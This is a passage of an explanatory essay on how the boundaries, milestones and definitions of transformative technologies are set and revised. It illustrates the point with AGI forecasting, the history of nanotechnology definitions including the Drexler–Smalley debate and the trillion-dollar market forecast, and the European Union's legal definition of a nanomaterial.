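# How the boundaries and milestones of transformative technologies are set and revised

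## What boundaries and milestones are, and how they move a forecast

A transformative technology changes how a whole society lives and produces, as steam power and electricity did. Before governments, investors and researchers can forecast when one will arrive, they have to decide what counts as part of the technology (its boundary) and what event would show that it had arrived (its milestone). Legislators make these choices when they write a regulation, companies when they sign a contract, survey designers when they word a question, and historians when they date a revolution long after it happened. People also revise these choices, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because the old wording has become inconvenient. A revision can move a forecast by decades even when nothing about the technology has changed.

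### The basic terms

A *boundary* is the rule for what belongs to a field or technology. A city sets a similar rule when it allows buses and taxis in a bus lane but not private minibuses. A *milestone* is a described event that people take as a sign that a technology has reached some stage, just as parents take a baby's first word as a sign that speech has begun. A *threshold* is the value of a measure at which something starts to count. Many doctors count a temperature of 38°C or higher as a fever, though nothing special happens in the body between 37.9°C and 38°C.

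An *operational definition* states a concept as a test or measurement that someone can carry out. For example, a cake is done if a skewer pushed into the middle comes out clean. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who worked on extreme pressures, gave the idea its name and much of its fame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that his experiments went beyond the range of every existing gauge, so he had to keep establishing new measures to know what pressure he had reached. In 1927 he wrote that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations that go with it. Philosophers now mostly regard that as too extreme for a theory of meaning, but the habit of defining terms this way suits forecasters well.

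A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what people care about. A diner in an unfamiliar town who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using the queue as a proxy for good food, which can't be judged from the street. *Resolution criteria* are the written conditions under which someone settles a forecasting question. Two friends who bet on a white Christmas need them to decide whether sleet or old snow on the ground counts. They can avoid an argument by agreeing in advance to use the airport weather station's record for 25 December.

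Metaculus is a website where thousands of people post forecasts. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a check named after Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The check is whether a genuine clairvoyant could say for certain that the event in the question came true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this check. The guidelines suggest several narrower questions that pass, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050, or whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency. None of these is quite the same as decline, though, because a country might keep the biggest economy while losing most of its influence.

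Loose wording in a forecast leads to disputes over whether the event happened. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells) for less than $100. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that as the deadline approached it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and the bet went to an arbiter. Tighter wording avoids such disputes but narrows what is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that forecasting platforms have to pick a verifiable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human breadth and level of ability. It adds that a narrower definition is easier to meet,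 so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those of surveys that use broader definitions.

### Capability milestones and impact milestones

A *capability milestone* describes what a technology can do, and an *impact milestone* describes what it does to the world, for example to economic growth. Sarma and colleagues put a stage between the two, in which people build the technology into products and everyday work. A system with some ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. It then spreads through this middle stage, and later its effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the ability will exist and economists mostly forecast its effects, so a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major change in the labour market until 2045 may both be right.

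Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose productivity gains came long after its first use. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879 and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, yet according to an account on the History News Network, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Steam-powered factories ran off one huge engine, with the floors stacked around it and drive belts all turning at the same speed. An owner who only replaced the engine with an electric motor still had a factory laid out for steam. The large gains came to owners who rearranged the work, which required new buildings and new habits. Sarma and colleagues put the lag between first adoption and gains across US manufacturing at two to four decades. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David drew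 the parallel with computers, which also seemed to be in use everywhere, and described economists' puzzlement that a wave of major inventions had coincided with disappointingly slow growth in measured productivity.

Reorganisation may also happen suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents can work directly with one another as well as under human managers. As the agents get better at particular tasks, firms may at first shrink, since each manager can do more with fewer people. Past a certain threshold of coordination, the agents can run an organisation by themselves, and the model economy can shift abruptly towards one giant AI firm. Before that threshold, rapid gains in capability bring rather little economic change. This result is theoretical and nobody has observed it, but it shows that a lack of economic change is only weak evidence that the technology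 is weak.

How far the electrical lag carries over to AI is uncertain. Factories had to be rebuilt one at a time, whereas software reaches people over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues say a sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment. They still distinguish between the stages but warn against assuming that the gaps between them will match past ones. A system that helps people make weapons is dangerous before it is widespread, so precautions ought to be tied to capability, while labour and education policy can wait for signs of impact.

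### One curve, several dates

Dates can fall years apart even when everyone is talking about capability. Suppose the share *p* of all tasks that a technology can do follows an S-curve: slow at first, fastest in the middle, slow again near the top. The usual mathematical form is the logistic curve. Its convenient property is that the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by the same factor every year. If *k* is the rate, the time it takes to get from a share *p*1 to a share *p*2 is

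(1/*k*) × ln[ (*p*2/(1 − *p*2)) / (*p*1/(1 − *p*1)) ]

Suppose *k* = 0.5 a year and everyone agrees the technology will reach half of all tasks at the start of 2030. Going from 50% to 90% raises the odds from 1 to 9, which takes ln(9)/0.5, or about 4.4 years. Going from 90% to 99% raises the odds another elevenfold, to 99, which takes about 4.8 more years.

| Share of tasks that counts as "arrival" | Odds | Years after 50% | Date |
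|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2030 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4 | 2034 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.2 | 2039 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 13.8 | 2043 |
| 100% | infinite | – | never |

Two people can accept the same curve, the same *k* and the same starting point, yet one will forecast 2030 and the other 2039 because they set the milestone at different levels. A third who insists on every task will say "never", which is correct under the model because the curve approaches 100% without reaching it. In reality the list of tasks is finite and somebody may well finish it, but any milestone that contains the word "all" can have this problem. Survey designers have run into something similar, with forecast dates differing by decades depending on whether they ask about machines doing every task or about the automation of every occupation.

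Real data look much like this, and they add a further choice, which is how good an answer must be to pass. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade the answers of 41 language models to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work tasks, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant usable as it stood, an 8 as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 better. On the same set of grades, the models passed 60% of the time if a 7 was enough, 49.7% if they needed an 8 and 27% if they needed a 9. A report could therefore truthfully say that AI can do "most" of this work, or only about a quarter of it.

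Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate at the lowest bar rose from roughly 60% to roughly 70% on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. In the formula, that gives a *k* of about 0.35 a year, which would bring success to 90% in about 2029 and 99% in about 2036. Mertens and colleagues also project slower progress near the top, with 88–97% success by 2030 at the lowest bar, depending on the length of the task, but near-perfect success at the level of an average worker only by about 2035. They consider these dates somewhat early because they doubt that computing power can keep growing at its past rate. They also warn that a different choice of formula could shift the dates most at the far end of the curve. All of these figures measure capability on tasks whose prompts already contained the necessary information, and gathering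 that information is often the most laborious part of the work in an actual office.

### When a definition has to change

Changing a definition invites suspicion when much depends on it, but some changes are unavoidable because new cases turn up that the old rule never covered. Bridgman's favourite example was length. A ruler can measure a table but not the distance to the moon, so astronomers time a beam of light there and back. He accepted calling both measurements "length" only if the two methods give the same number, within experimental error, wherever both can be used.

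Better measurement also forces changes. When electronic timing replaced stopwatches, sprinters' measured times got slightly slower, because timekeepers react late to the starting gun and so record times that are too short. Athletics officials could no longer treat hand and electronic times as equivalent.

The most contentious changes follow when something meets a proxy without having the quality the proxy stood for. For example, a school's exam results rise sharply because the teachers have drilled last year's papers, but the pupils understand no more than before, so the exam board rewrites the paper. Factual recall was once a reasonable sign of an educated mind, but Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Google's search engine has beaten any single human at it for at least a decade, and nobody has described it as AGI.

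*Moving the goalposts* means making a milestone harder after somebody has met or nearly met it, without a reason that would have held before. From outside, it can look the same as a justified revision. The test is whether the people involved would have accepted the reason for the change before they knew the result.

Suppose a runner bets her friends that she can finish a marathon in under three hours. She finishes in 2:58, but a surveyor then finds that the course was 600 metres short. Her friends are right to refuse to pay, because everybody would have agreed on the day of the bet that a marathon means the full distance. If they refuse instead because modern shoes have made three hours nothing special, they are moving the goalposts, since they knew about the shoes when they made the bet. A strong tailwind is a harder case to judge. Sprint records have a wind limit, but friends betting on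 a marathon usually haven't thought about wind, and honest people could disagree over what they would have said. It is probably sensible to pay the bet as worded and specify a wind limit in the next one.

The test depends on what people would have accepted, whether or not they had thought of it. Its weakness is that it relies on memory. People who have just lost are poor judges of what they used to believe, so a written record helps a lot. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question once forecasting has opened, because people have already committed themselves on the old wording, and it normally notes any change on the question's page. The test also applies in the other direction, to someone who quietly lowers a bar to announce that a technology has arrived.

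Revising a milestone, even for good reason, doesn't undo a result reached under the old definition. Bridgman held that, strictly, every set of operations should have its own name. Forecasters could reasonably follow him by recording the date on which something met the milestone as written, then opening a new question under a new title. Otherwise a chart of forecasts over time will show a jump that has nothing to do with the technology.

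### Words that people cannot stop arguing about

All this assumes that the parties could have agreed at the start, which isn't possible for some words. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) imagined a championship in a kind of bowling, with no points or referees, in which the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin, and each team's supporters sincerely call their own side the champions. Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice work like this. Such a concept is a term of praise for an achievement with several parts. People can rank the parts in different orders, and circumstances may change the achievement unpredictably. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. The dispute is a real contest rather than a confusion only if all sides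 also look back to a common model (for democrats, a long tradition of revolts against inequality) and their rivalry plausibly helps to sustain that model's achievement. A person can have sound reasons for changing sides, but no general principle will ever decide the winner. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds several of these features in "AGI", leaves open whether people who use the term share a common model, and predicts that better evidence about AI systems will not by itself end the argument.

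Gallie's disputants argue about merit, but the sociologist Thomas Gieryn looked at what people stand to gain from where a line is drawn. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used "boundary-work" for the way scientists credit science with selected qualities to set it apart from something else in the public's eyes. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Against the clergy, Tyndall described science as practical and grounded in observable fact. Against engineers, who were getting the credit for steam and the telegraph, he described it as theoretical and worth studying for its own sake, like Homer. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, since science is all of those things and Tyndall chose the side that helped his case for public money and a place in the universities. Gieryn expected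 boundary-work wherever a profession wants to expand into someone else's territory, shut out rivals or escape outside control. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, worried that the government would restrict publication to keep research from the Soviet Union, drew a firm line between basic science and its applications. The panel nearly dropped that line in the part of its report about what research did for the country's technology.

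## Nanotechnology: from molecular assemblers to anything under 100 nanometres

Scientists and officials worked hard to define what counts as "nanotechnology", with money and public trust at stake. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or about two to twenty atoms in a row. Since 1974 people have used the word for machining accurate to a single atom, for imagined machines that would build things molecule by molecule, and for almost any material or device that owes its usefulness to structures smaller than 100 nanometres. The imagined machines made the word famous, but nobody has built them yet. The US government adopted the last and broadest meaning, and had spent about $40 billion under it by 2023. A forecast of a trillion-dollar market also came true under that meaning.

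### From Feynman to Drexler

Histories of nanotechnology usually start with "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", an after-dinner talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave in Pasadena on 29 December 1959. Feynman said he could see nothing in the principles of physics to prevent people from arranging matter atom by atom. He also offered $1,000 to the first person to shrink a page of a book 25,000 times in each direction, so that reading it would require an electron microscope. The word "nanotechnology" did not yet exist, and Feynman drew no boundary around a field. The historian McCray (2005) points out in *Will Small be Beautiful* that Feynman never did any research in the area. Later advocates turned the talk into the field's origin story, partly because a Nobel laureate's name gave them authority.

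Norio Taniguchi coined the word at a production-engineering conference in Tokyo in 1974, in a paper on semiconductor manufacturing. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the field, quotes him as saying that "nano-technology" was mainly the "separation, consolidation, and deformation of materials by one atom or one molecule". This definition is about the precision of the process, so the product can be any size. Polishing a coin-sized lens to within an atom's thickness would qualify.

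K. Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was after something much more ambitious. In a 1981 paper he argued that once chemists could design proteins, they could use them as parts for molecular machines, and those machines could make better ones. In the end people would be able to build devices and materials with every atom specified. He took the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), under the name "nanotechnology", and at its centre he put the molecular assembler. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, printed Drexler's own definition of assemblers: "proposed devices able to guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision". Nanotechnology was whatever advanced abilities followed from having them. The book promised clean production of almost anything, and it warned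 that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. (Whether an assembler has to copy itself at all is a separate question, which belongs with self-replicating machines.)

### A definition that agencies could use

Drexler's definition was no use to research funders because it covered nothing that existed. Meanwhile, laboratories were making progress at small scales without assemblers. In 1990 two IBM researchers reported that they had moved 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface, cooled almost to absolute zero, to spell the company's name. Chemists were also making new kinds of particles, and physicists were measuring them.

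Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (the main US funder of basic research outside medicine), wanted to bring such work into one national programme. In *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Roco (2007) recalls having ten minutes to make the case at the White House in March 1999. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative the following January. Roco's group had prepared a definition that covers work to understand and control matter at "approximately" 1 to 100 nanometres, where "unique phenomena enable novel applications". *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023) repeats this definition.

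The definition's requirement of unique phenomena matters as much as its size range. Size alone isn't enough, Roco wrote in 2007, because everything has structure at the nanoscale, including wood and table salt. The structure also has to do something that larger pieces of the same material don't. Gold is yellow in a ring, for instance, but particles of it a few nanometres across can turn a liquid red. The range is only approximate because nothing special happens at exactly 100 nanometres, but the European Union had to set exact limits when it later wrote the range into law.

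The Initiative also published a stricter definition. As given in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review by outside experts, it requires a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, new properties that come from small size, and the ability to control or manipulate matter at the atomic scale. The third requirement excludes objects like the Lycurgus Cup, a Roman glass vessel in the British Museum. The cup meets the first two because its unusual colours come from nanometre-sized particles of gold and silver alloy. But McCray notes that the particles are scattered haphazardly through the glass, and few people would call its makers nanotechnologists, since they did not know the particles were there.

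| Definition | Stain-resistant coating | Computer chip | Molecular assembler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taniguchi (1974): processing by single atoms or molecules | No | Only if the manufacturing is that fine | Yes |
| Drexler (1986): abilities based on assemblers | No | Only if assemblers built it | Yes |
| The Initiative (2000): about 1–100 nm, with new properties | Yes, if its nanoscale structure repels the stain | Yes, if features under 100 nm give it new behaviour | Yes |

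An assembler would count as nanotechnology under every one of these definitions, so Drexler's goal stayed within the field. But the Initiative widened the field to include thousands of projects that laboratories could start immediately, while his goal remained a remote possibility.

The stricter version, which requires atomic control, would probably exclude the trousers. To count spending, however, agencies followed a White House budget office definition that required the size range and the new properties but covered almost anything a researcher might do with such structures, from modelling to use. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) reports that federal nanotechnology funding rose from $464 million in 2001 to an estimated $605 million in 2002. Some of the officials coordinating the Initiative attributed 25–30% of the increase to agencies reclassifying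 or reallocating research money they already had. Without that $35–42 million, the year's growth would have been about 22% instead of 30%. Some of this money may still reflect a real change of direction, because the estimate includes reallocated funds as well as existing research that was only relabelled.

### The argument over fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He was the National Nanotechnology Initiative's most persuasive witness in Congress, and he credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his own nanoscale work. But he had come to think that assemblers were impossible, and that the whole field might lose public support because of frightening stories about them. He argued against their feasibility in *Scientific American* in September 2001.

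1. To build with atomic precision, an assembler must control every atom near the site of a reaction. There may be a dozen of them in a space about a nanometre across.
2. Controlling an atom means holding it with some kind of finger.
3. Fingers consist of atoms too, so there is no room for enough of them (the "fat fingers" problem).
4. An atom tends to bond to whatever is holding it, so a finger often couldn't let go in the right place (the "sticky fingers" problem).

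Putting every atom in its place, he concluded, "would require magic fingers", a phrase the Foresight Institute has quoted against him ever since.

Drexler answered later that year with several colleagues, and again in open letters in 2003. He said that an assembler doesn't need fingers, and that since 1981 he had proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, never gripping single atoms. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay attached to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. In the same way, someone pushing a plug into a socket doesn't have to steer each pin. His working example was the ribosome, the molecular machine in cells that makes proteins by joining building blocks in a precise order without fingers.

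Smalley's reply appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003, in the exchange that Baum introduced. He welcomed what he saw as a concession about single atoms and said the same problem applied to larger building blocks, since each contains several atoms that might go astray. But he also agreed that a tool resembling an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) could do precise chemistry. He thus seems to have abandoned the claim that precise chemistry requires fingers, and Drexler had the stronger argument on this point.

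Smalley then asked where an assembler would get its enzymes and what it could build with them. Enzymes and ribosomes, he said, work only in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and biology has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He argued that a wet assembler could make little beyond the kinds of material found in living things, while a dry one would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", which he asked Drexler to describe.

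Drexler chose the dry option, describing desktop factories without enzymes, living cells or swarms of tiny robots. Conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices, which would press them together at the right place and angle. Other chemical groups fixed nearby would do the job of water and catalysts in ordinary reactions. Holding the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions, and if a set-up still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the set-up or choose another product. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. He calculated that, for "suitably chosen reactants", the machinery could perform millions of steps a second about as reliably as a computer performs switching operations.

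Smalley thought those three words left out the whole difficulty. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the right one needs many atoms to move in a coordinated way that a push along a few directions can't control. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably. Something like an enzyme would have to guide the rest, and it would need a liquid to work in.

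The disagreement is therefore about how many reactions can be guided mechanically, which only experiments could settle. The few experiments done by the early 2000s gave some support to both sides. As the National Research Council committee recounted in 2006, researchers had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drive every step of one simple organic reaction. Others had removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put single phosphorus atoms in selected places. So at least some reactions can be guided this way. The committee also described enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures far outside those of a living cell, and noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery setting. Smalley's rule about water was too strong. But the experiments were slow and extremely difficult, and still a very long way from a molecular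 factory.

The two men were also picturing different machines. Smalley kept returning to the self-copying robot of Drexler's popular 1986 book, while Drexler was defending a factory fixed to a desk. Drexler had published the factory design in a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992, nine years before Smalley's article, so he did not adopt it in response to Smalley's criticism. Readers who knew only the popular book could understandably have missed it. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children", after reading essays in which nearly half of the pupils assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

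### What Congress asked, and the answer it got

Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed the Initiative into permanent law. The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. Its definition of nanotechnology sets no size limit. It covers work at the atomic, molecular and "supramolecular" levels (clusters of molecules) aimed at fundamentally new molecular organisation, properties and functions, which describes Drexler's machines better than it describes stain-resistant trousers.

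An earlier version of the bill called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's goal, was technically feasible. Late in the process, legislators changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules form ordered patterns on their own, as they do when water freezes. In 2004 the magazine The New Atlantis reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for companies already selling nanotechnology, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The Alliance's president publicly mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had done it. Foresight complained to the news site Nanotechnology Now that there was no point in studying whether self-assembly was feasible, since nature and chemists do it all the time.

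Both houses had passed the bill in November, so the printed exchange between Drexler and Smalley came too late to influence its wording, but the wider quarrel did influence it. Companies and many scientists wanted to distance themselves from Drexler's vision, which they considered embarrassing or a threat to their funding, even though it had helped to bring in that funding. In 1998 the president's science adviser, Neal Lane, told Congress to expect manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler. During the House debate in 2003, Representative Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The field's promoters could describe nanotechnology broadly when they spoke of its promise and narrowly when they decided what to fund, much as John Tyndall described science differently to clergymen and engineers.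 The New Atlantis argued that politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's version, but most of the money went to other research, as Foresight itself acknowledges.

The act gave the feasibility study to the National Research Council, which made it a chapter of the 2006 review. The council's committee easily answered yes to the literal question, because manufacturers already used self-assembly to make both materials, such as membranes that let only some substances through, and simple devices, such as sensors for medical tests. The committee then decided on its own initiative to consider whether people could build manufacturing systems that assemble complex, many-part products with molecular precision, a question close to the one legislators had deleted.

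Simple self-assembly can't reliably make objects with many parts, the committee explained, because it can't correct mistakes. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going in wrongly, an object with 1,000 parts comes out perfect about 90% of the time, and one with 10,000 parts 37% of the time. With 100,000 parts, about one attempt in 22,000 produces a perfect object. Cells and factories get round the problem by sorting parts, checking them and restricting how they can move, and any system like Drexler's would have to do the same.

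The committee did not judge whether such a system could work. It accepted that Drexler's technical arguments used established science, but found them hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. Calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it. The committee said the speed, error rates and efficiency that such systems might eventually reach could not "be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which came 54 years before the first satellite, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the long-term theory.

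Drexler could fairly read this as a rejection of Smalley's claim of impossibility, and sceptics could read it as a polite statement that there was nothing yet to fund. The National Research Council committee was less open-minded about risk. Congress had asked about standards for self-replicating machines and for the use of nanotechnology in artificial intelligence. In its preface, the committee called assessing the more "futuristic" topics "premature and speculative at best", and it concentrated on health, safety and the environment.

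### A new name and a prize with fixed dimensions

By then Drexler had stopped arguing over what "nanotechnology" meant. In 2003 he explained that he had renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing" because people used "nanotechnology" for so many current activities. From 2005 to 2007 Foresight and the research organisation Battelle worked on a roadmap for "productive nanosystems". In his 2013 book *Radical Abundance* Drexler called the goal "atomically precise manufacturing".

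The last of these names, "atomically precise manufacturing", defines the technology by precision instead of size. Each atom in the product must be where the design puts it, whether the product is as small as a virus or as large as a car. This excludes coatings. It also excludes ordinary chips, since in 2006 a transistor part 40 nanometres long could vary by a few nanometres and still pass inspection. Precision alone would include too much, because every molecule of aspirin is atomically precise and chemists have been making it for over a century. The word "manufacturing" adds the requirement that machines control where molecules go and build large, complicated things from them. The new name also leaves out tiny robots and self-copying, the two ideas that had caused most of the alarm. Dropping "nanotechnology" meant giving up the word that had attracted the funding, but people no longer had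 to guess which technology Drexler meant. Percy Bridgman's rule that each set of operations should have its own name would also have called for a separate name here.

Foresight had meanwhile tried to fix a milestone on the way to the goal. It announced the Feynman Grand Prize in the mid-1990s, offering $250,000 to whoever first built two devices. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give the rules:

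- A robotic arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side and move to any sequence of positions within a 50-nanometre cube. It has to be accurate to 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of most atoms, and make at least 1,000 such movements a second for a full minute.
- A computing device must fit inside a 50-nanometre cube and correctly add any two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255), ignoring any overflow. It must write out its answer as a pattern of tiny bumps on an atomically level surface.
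- The winner must supply at least 32 copies of each device, some of which the judges may destroy in testing. The devices do not have to copy themselves.

This milestone is clearer than most in the field, because anyone who knew all the facts could say whether it had been met. The requirement for 32 copies also rules out a single lucky success. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* page, which lists winners up to 2025, nobody has claimed the Grand Prize. The smaller annual prizes reward progress towards the goal. David Baker, for example, won one in 2004 for work on protein design and received a Nobel Prize in 2024.

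The Grand Prize is an imperfect proxy for Drexler's technology. The arm has to move accurately, but nothing in the rules as Freitas and Merkle describe them requires it to make a chemical bond. Someone could win with an arm that can't build anything, without adding to Smalley's short list of workable reactions. A laboratory might also learn to build useful products with atomic precision using designed proteins in water, and never need an arm or an adder of the prescribed shape. The prize remains unclaimed after three decades, which is good evidence that machines of this particular kind are hard to make, but weaker evidence about atomically precise manufacturing by other routes.

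### A trillion dollars by 2015

Drexler's definition gave forecasters very little basis for predicting a date. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* answered the question of when molecular nanotechnology would arrive with "No one knows". Researchers could calculate how molecular machines would behave but could only guess how long they would take to develop.

The Initiative's definition covered things that companies could already sell, so its supporters could forecast the value of the market by a given date. In 2000 Roco and colleagues at the National Science Foundation estimated that the world market for products incorporating nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion by 2015 and require about two million workers. They drew on consultations between 1997 and 1999 with experts in companies and universities in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Advocates of public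 funding regularly cited the market figure, which is an impact milestone measured in sales.

Roco (2023) reports that the market passed the mark early. Industry surveys estimated it at about $1,190 billion in 2013, of which $284 billion was in the United States, and at about $3 trillion in 2020. The totals include products that need nanotechnology to be competitive, and they count the full value of the first complete device or system that contains the nanoscale part because, Roco explains, the value of the part alone is difficult to separate out.

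Counting the full price of such products is reasonable. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which Roco counts, deliver their genetic message inside fatty particles around 100 nanometres across. The vaccines would hardly work without these particles, so it is hard to say what fraction of the price belongs to nanotechnology. The forecast was also worded as covering "products incorporating nanotechnology", so counting whole products doesn't change its terms afterwards, and as worded it came true.

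The forecast would not have come true if only the value of the nanotechnology in each product had been counted. If a $60 pair of trousers has a coating worth $1, counting the whole product adds $60 to the market, while counting only the coating adds $1. Nobody knows the average share of a product's value that comes from nanotechnology, but a tenth will do as an illustration.

| What counts | Sales in 2013 | $1 trillion by 2015? |
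|---|---|---|
| Whole products that depend on nanotechnology to compete (Roco's rule) | $1,190 billion | Yes, two years early |
| The nanoscale parts only, if they are a tenth of the value | About $119 billion | No |
| Products built by molecular assemblers | Nothing | No |

Under the content rule, the 2013 total would pass only if nanoscale parts made up at least 84% of its value. Even the $3 trillion total for 2020 would pass only if they made up at least a third.

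Computer chips raise a further difficulty, because chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades and would presumably have gone below 100 nanometres whatever anyone called it. By Roco's figures, chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres accounted for no semiconductor sales in 2000, about 60% of them ($90 billion) in 2010 and 80–90% ($350 billion) in 2020. If a chip must also show new nanoscale behaviour, as the Initiative's own definition seems to demand, the share falls to about 30% in 2010 and 70–80% in 2020. Roco's 2007 comparison of government investment in nanotechnology left out microelectronics, so the later sales figures include many chips whose research budgets are missing from the investment figures.

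The growth rates are also odd. Roco gives $335 billion for 2010 and $1,190 billion for 2013, an increase of about 53% a year, but growth from 2013 to 2020 is only 14% a year. Steady growth of 25% a year from the 2010 figure would have reached $1 trillion in 2015, when the forecasters expected it. Either the products spread very fast for three years and then slowed down, or the 2013 survey included more of them than the earlier one.

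Roco's figure of 2.38 million workers in 2013 comes from dividing sales of $1,190 billion by an assumed $500,000 or so in revenue per worker. No one counted the workers, so the figure does not separately confirm the forecast of two million. Roco's statement that nanotechnology revenue equalled about 3.6% of US gross domestic product in 2020 also needs care, because revenue includes the cost of parts bought from other firms, while gross domestic product counts those parts only once.

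Roco also divided the field's future into four stages, with dates. *Passive* nanostructures, such as coatings and strengthened plastics, do one fixed job. *Active* ones, such as transistors or drugs that release their contents at a target, change while they work. *Nanosystems* combine many such parts that work together, and in *molecular nanosystems* individual molecules act as designed devices. This last stage is close to what Drexler had in mind in 1981. In the 2007 account, the Initiative's research was to move from passive structures in 2001–2005 to molecular systems after 2015.

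In 2023 Roco reported that the field had moved through the stages about on time, with active structures after 2005, nanosystems after 2010 and molecular nanosystems after 2015. The evidence was the changing mix of topics in scientific papers. This is a fair measure of researchers' attention, which the plan was meant to shift, but not of what anyone can build, because scientists can write thousands of papers about molecular machines without making one that works well enough to manufacture anything. On Drexler's definition, the field would still have no products.

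## The European Union's legal definition of a nanomaterial

A company needs a precise definition of "nanomaterial" to know whether its powder requires extra safety tests, while a research agency can work with a vague one because it risks only an ill-fitting grant. In 2009 the European Parliament called for a definition that EU laws could share, and the European Commission, which proposes those laws, began writing one. It took the range of 1 to 100 nanometres from research policy but dropped the word "approximately". It also had to decide what share of a material's particles must be that small, since most solid materials contain a few. Scientists suggested 0.15% in 2010. The Commission proposed 1% in a draft that October and adopted 50% a year later, but allowed particular laws to set a lower threshold. In 2022 it kept the 50% threshold and removed that option.

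### How 1% became 50%

The first figure, 0.15%, came from the Commission's Scientific Committee on Emerging and Newly Identified Health Risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011), the committee found no scientific evidence for setting the upper limit at 100 nanometres, so it considered the spread of a material's particle sizes as well as their average. Suppose the particles in a powder average 250 nanometres across, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 50. If their sizes follow a bell curve, about 0.15% of them are more than three standard deviations below the average, or smaller than 100 nanometres. The powder would just qualify as a nanomaterial under the committee's approach, although its average particle size is two and a half times the 100-nanometre limit.

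Manufacturers objected early, when the Nanotechnology Industries Association rejected the 0.15% threshold in its evidence to the committee's 2010 consultation. It asked for a definition based on the physical effects that appear when a material is confined to a very small space. The request was reasonable, since those effects are much of the reason size matters. According to EUbusiness' *Commission Recommendation on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011), the Commission answered that such a definition would be circular, because the definition was meant to identify which materials to test, and nobody knows whether a material has unusual properties before testing it.

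*EC Begins Consultation on Recommendation on Definition of the Term Nanomaterial* (Bergeson, 2010) describes the Commission's October draft, which was meant to provide one broad term for all its legislation. A material would qualify if more than 1% of its particles were in the size range, if it had internal or surface structures in that range, or if its surface area was very large for its volume. The second criterion would probably have covered computer chips.

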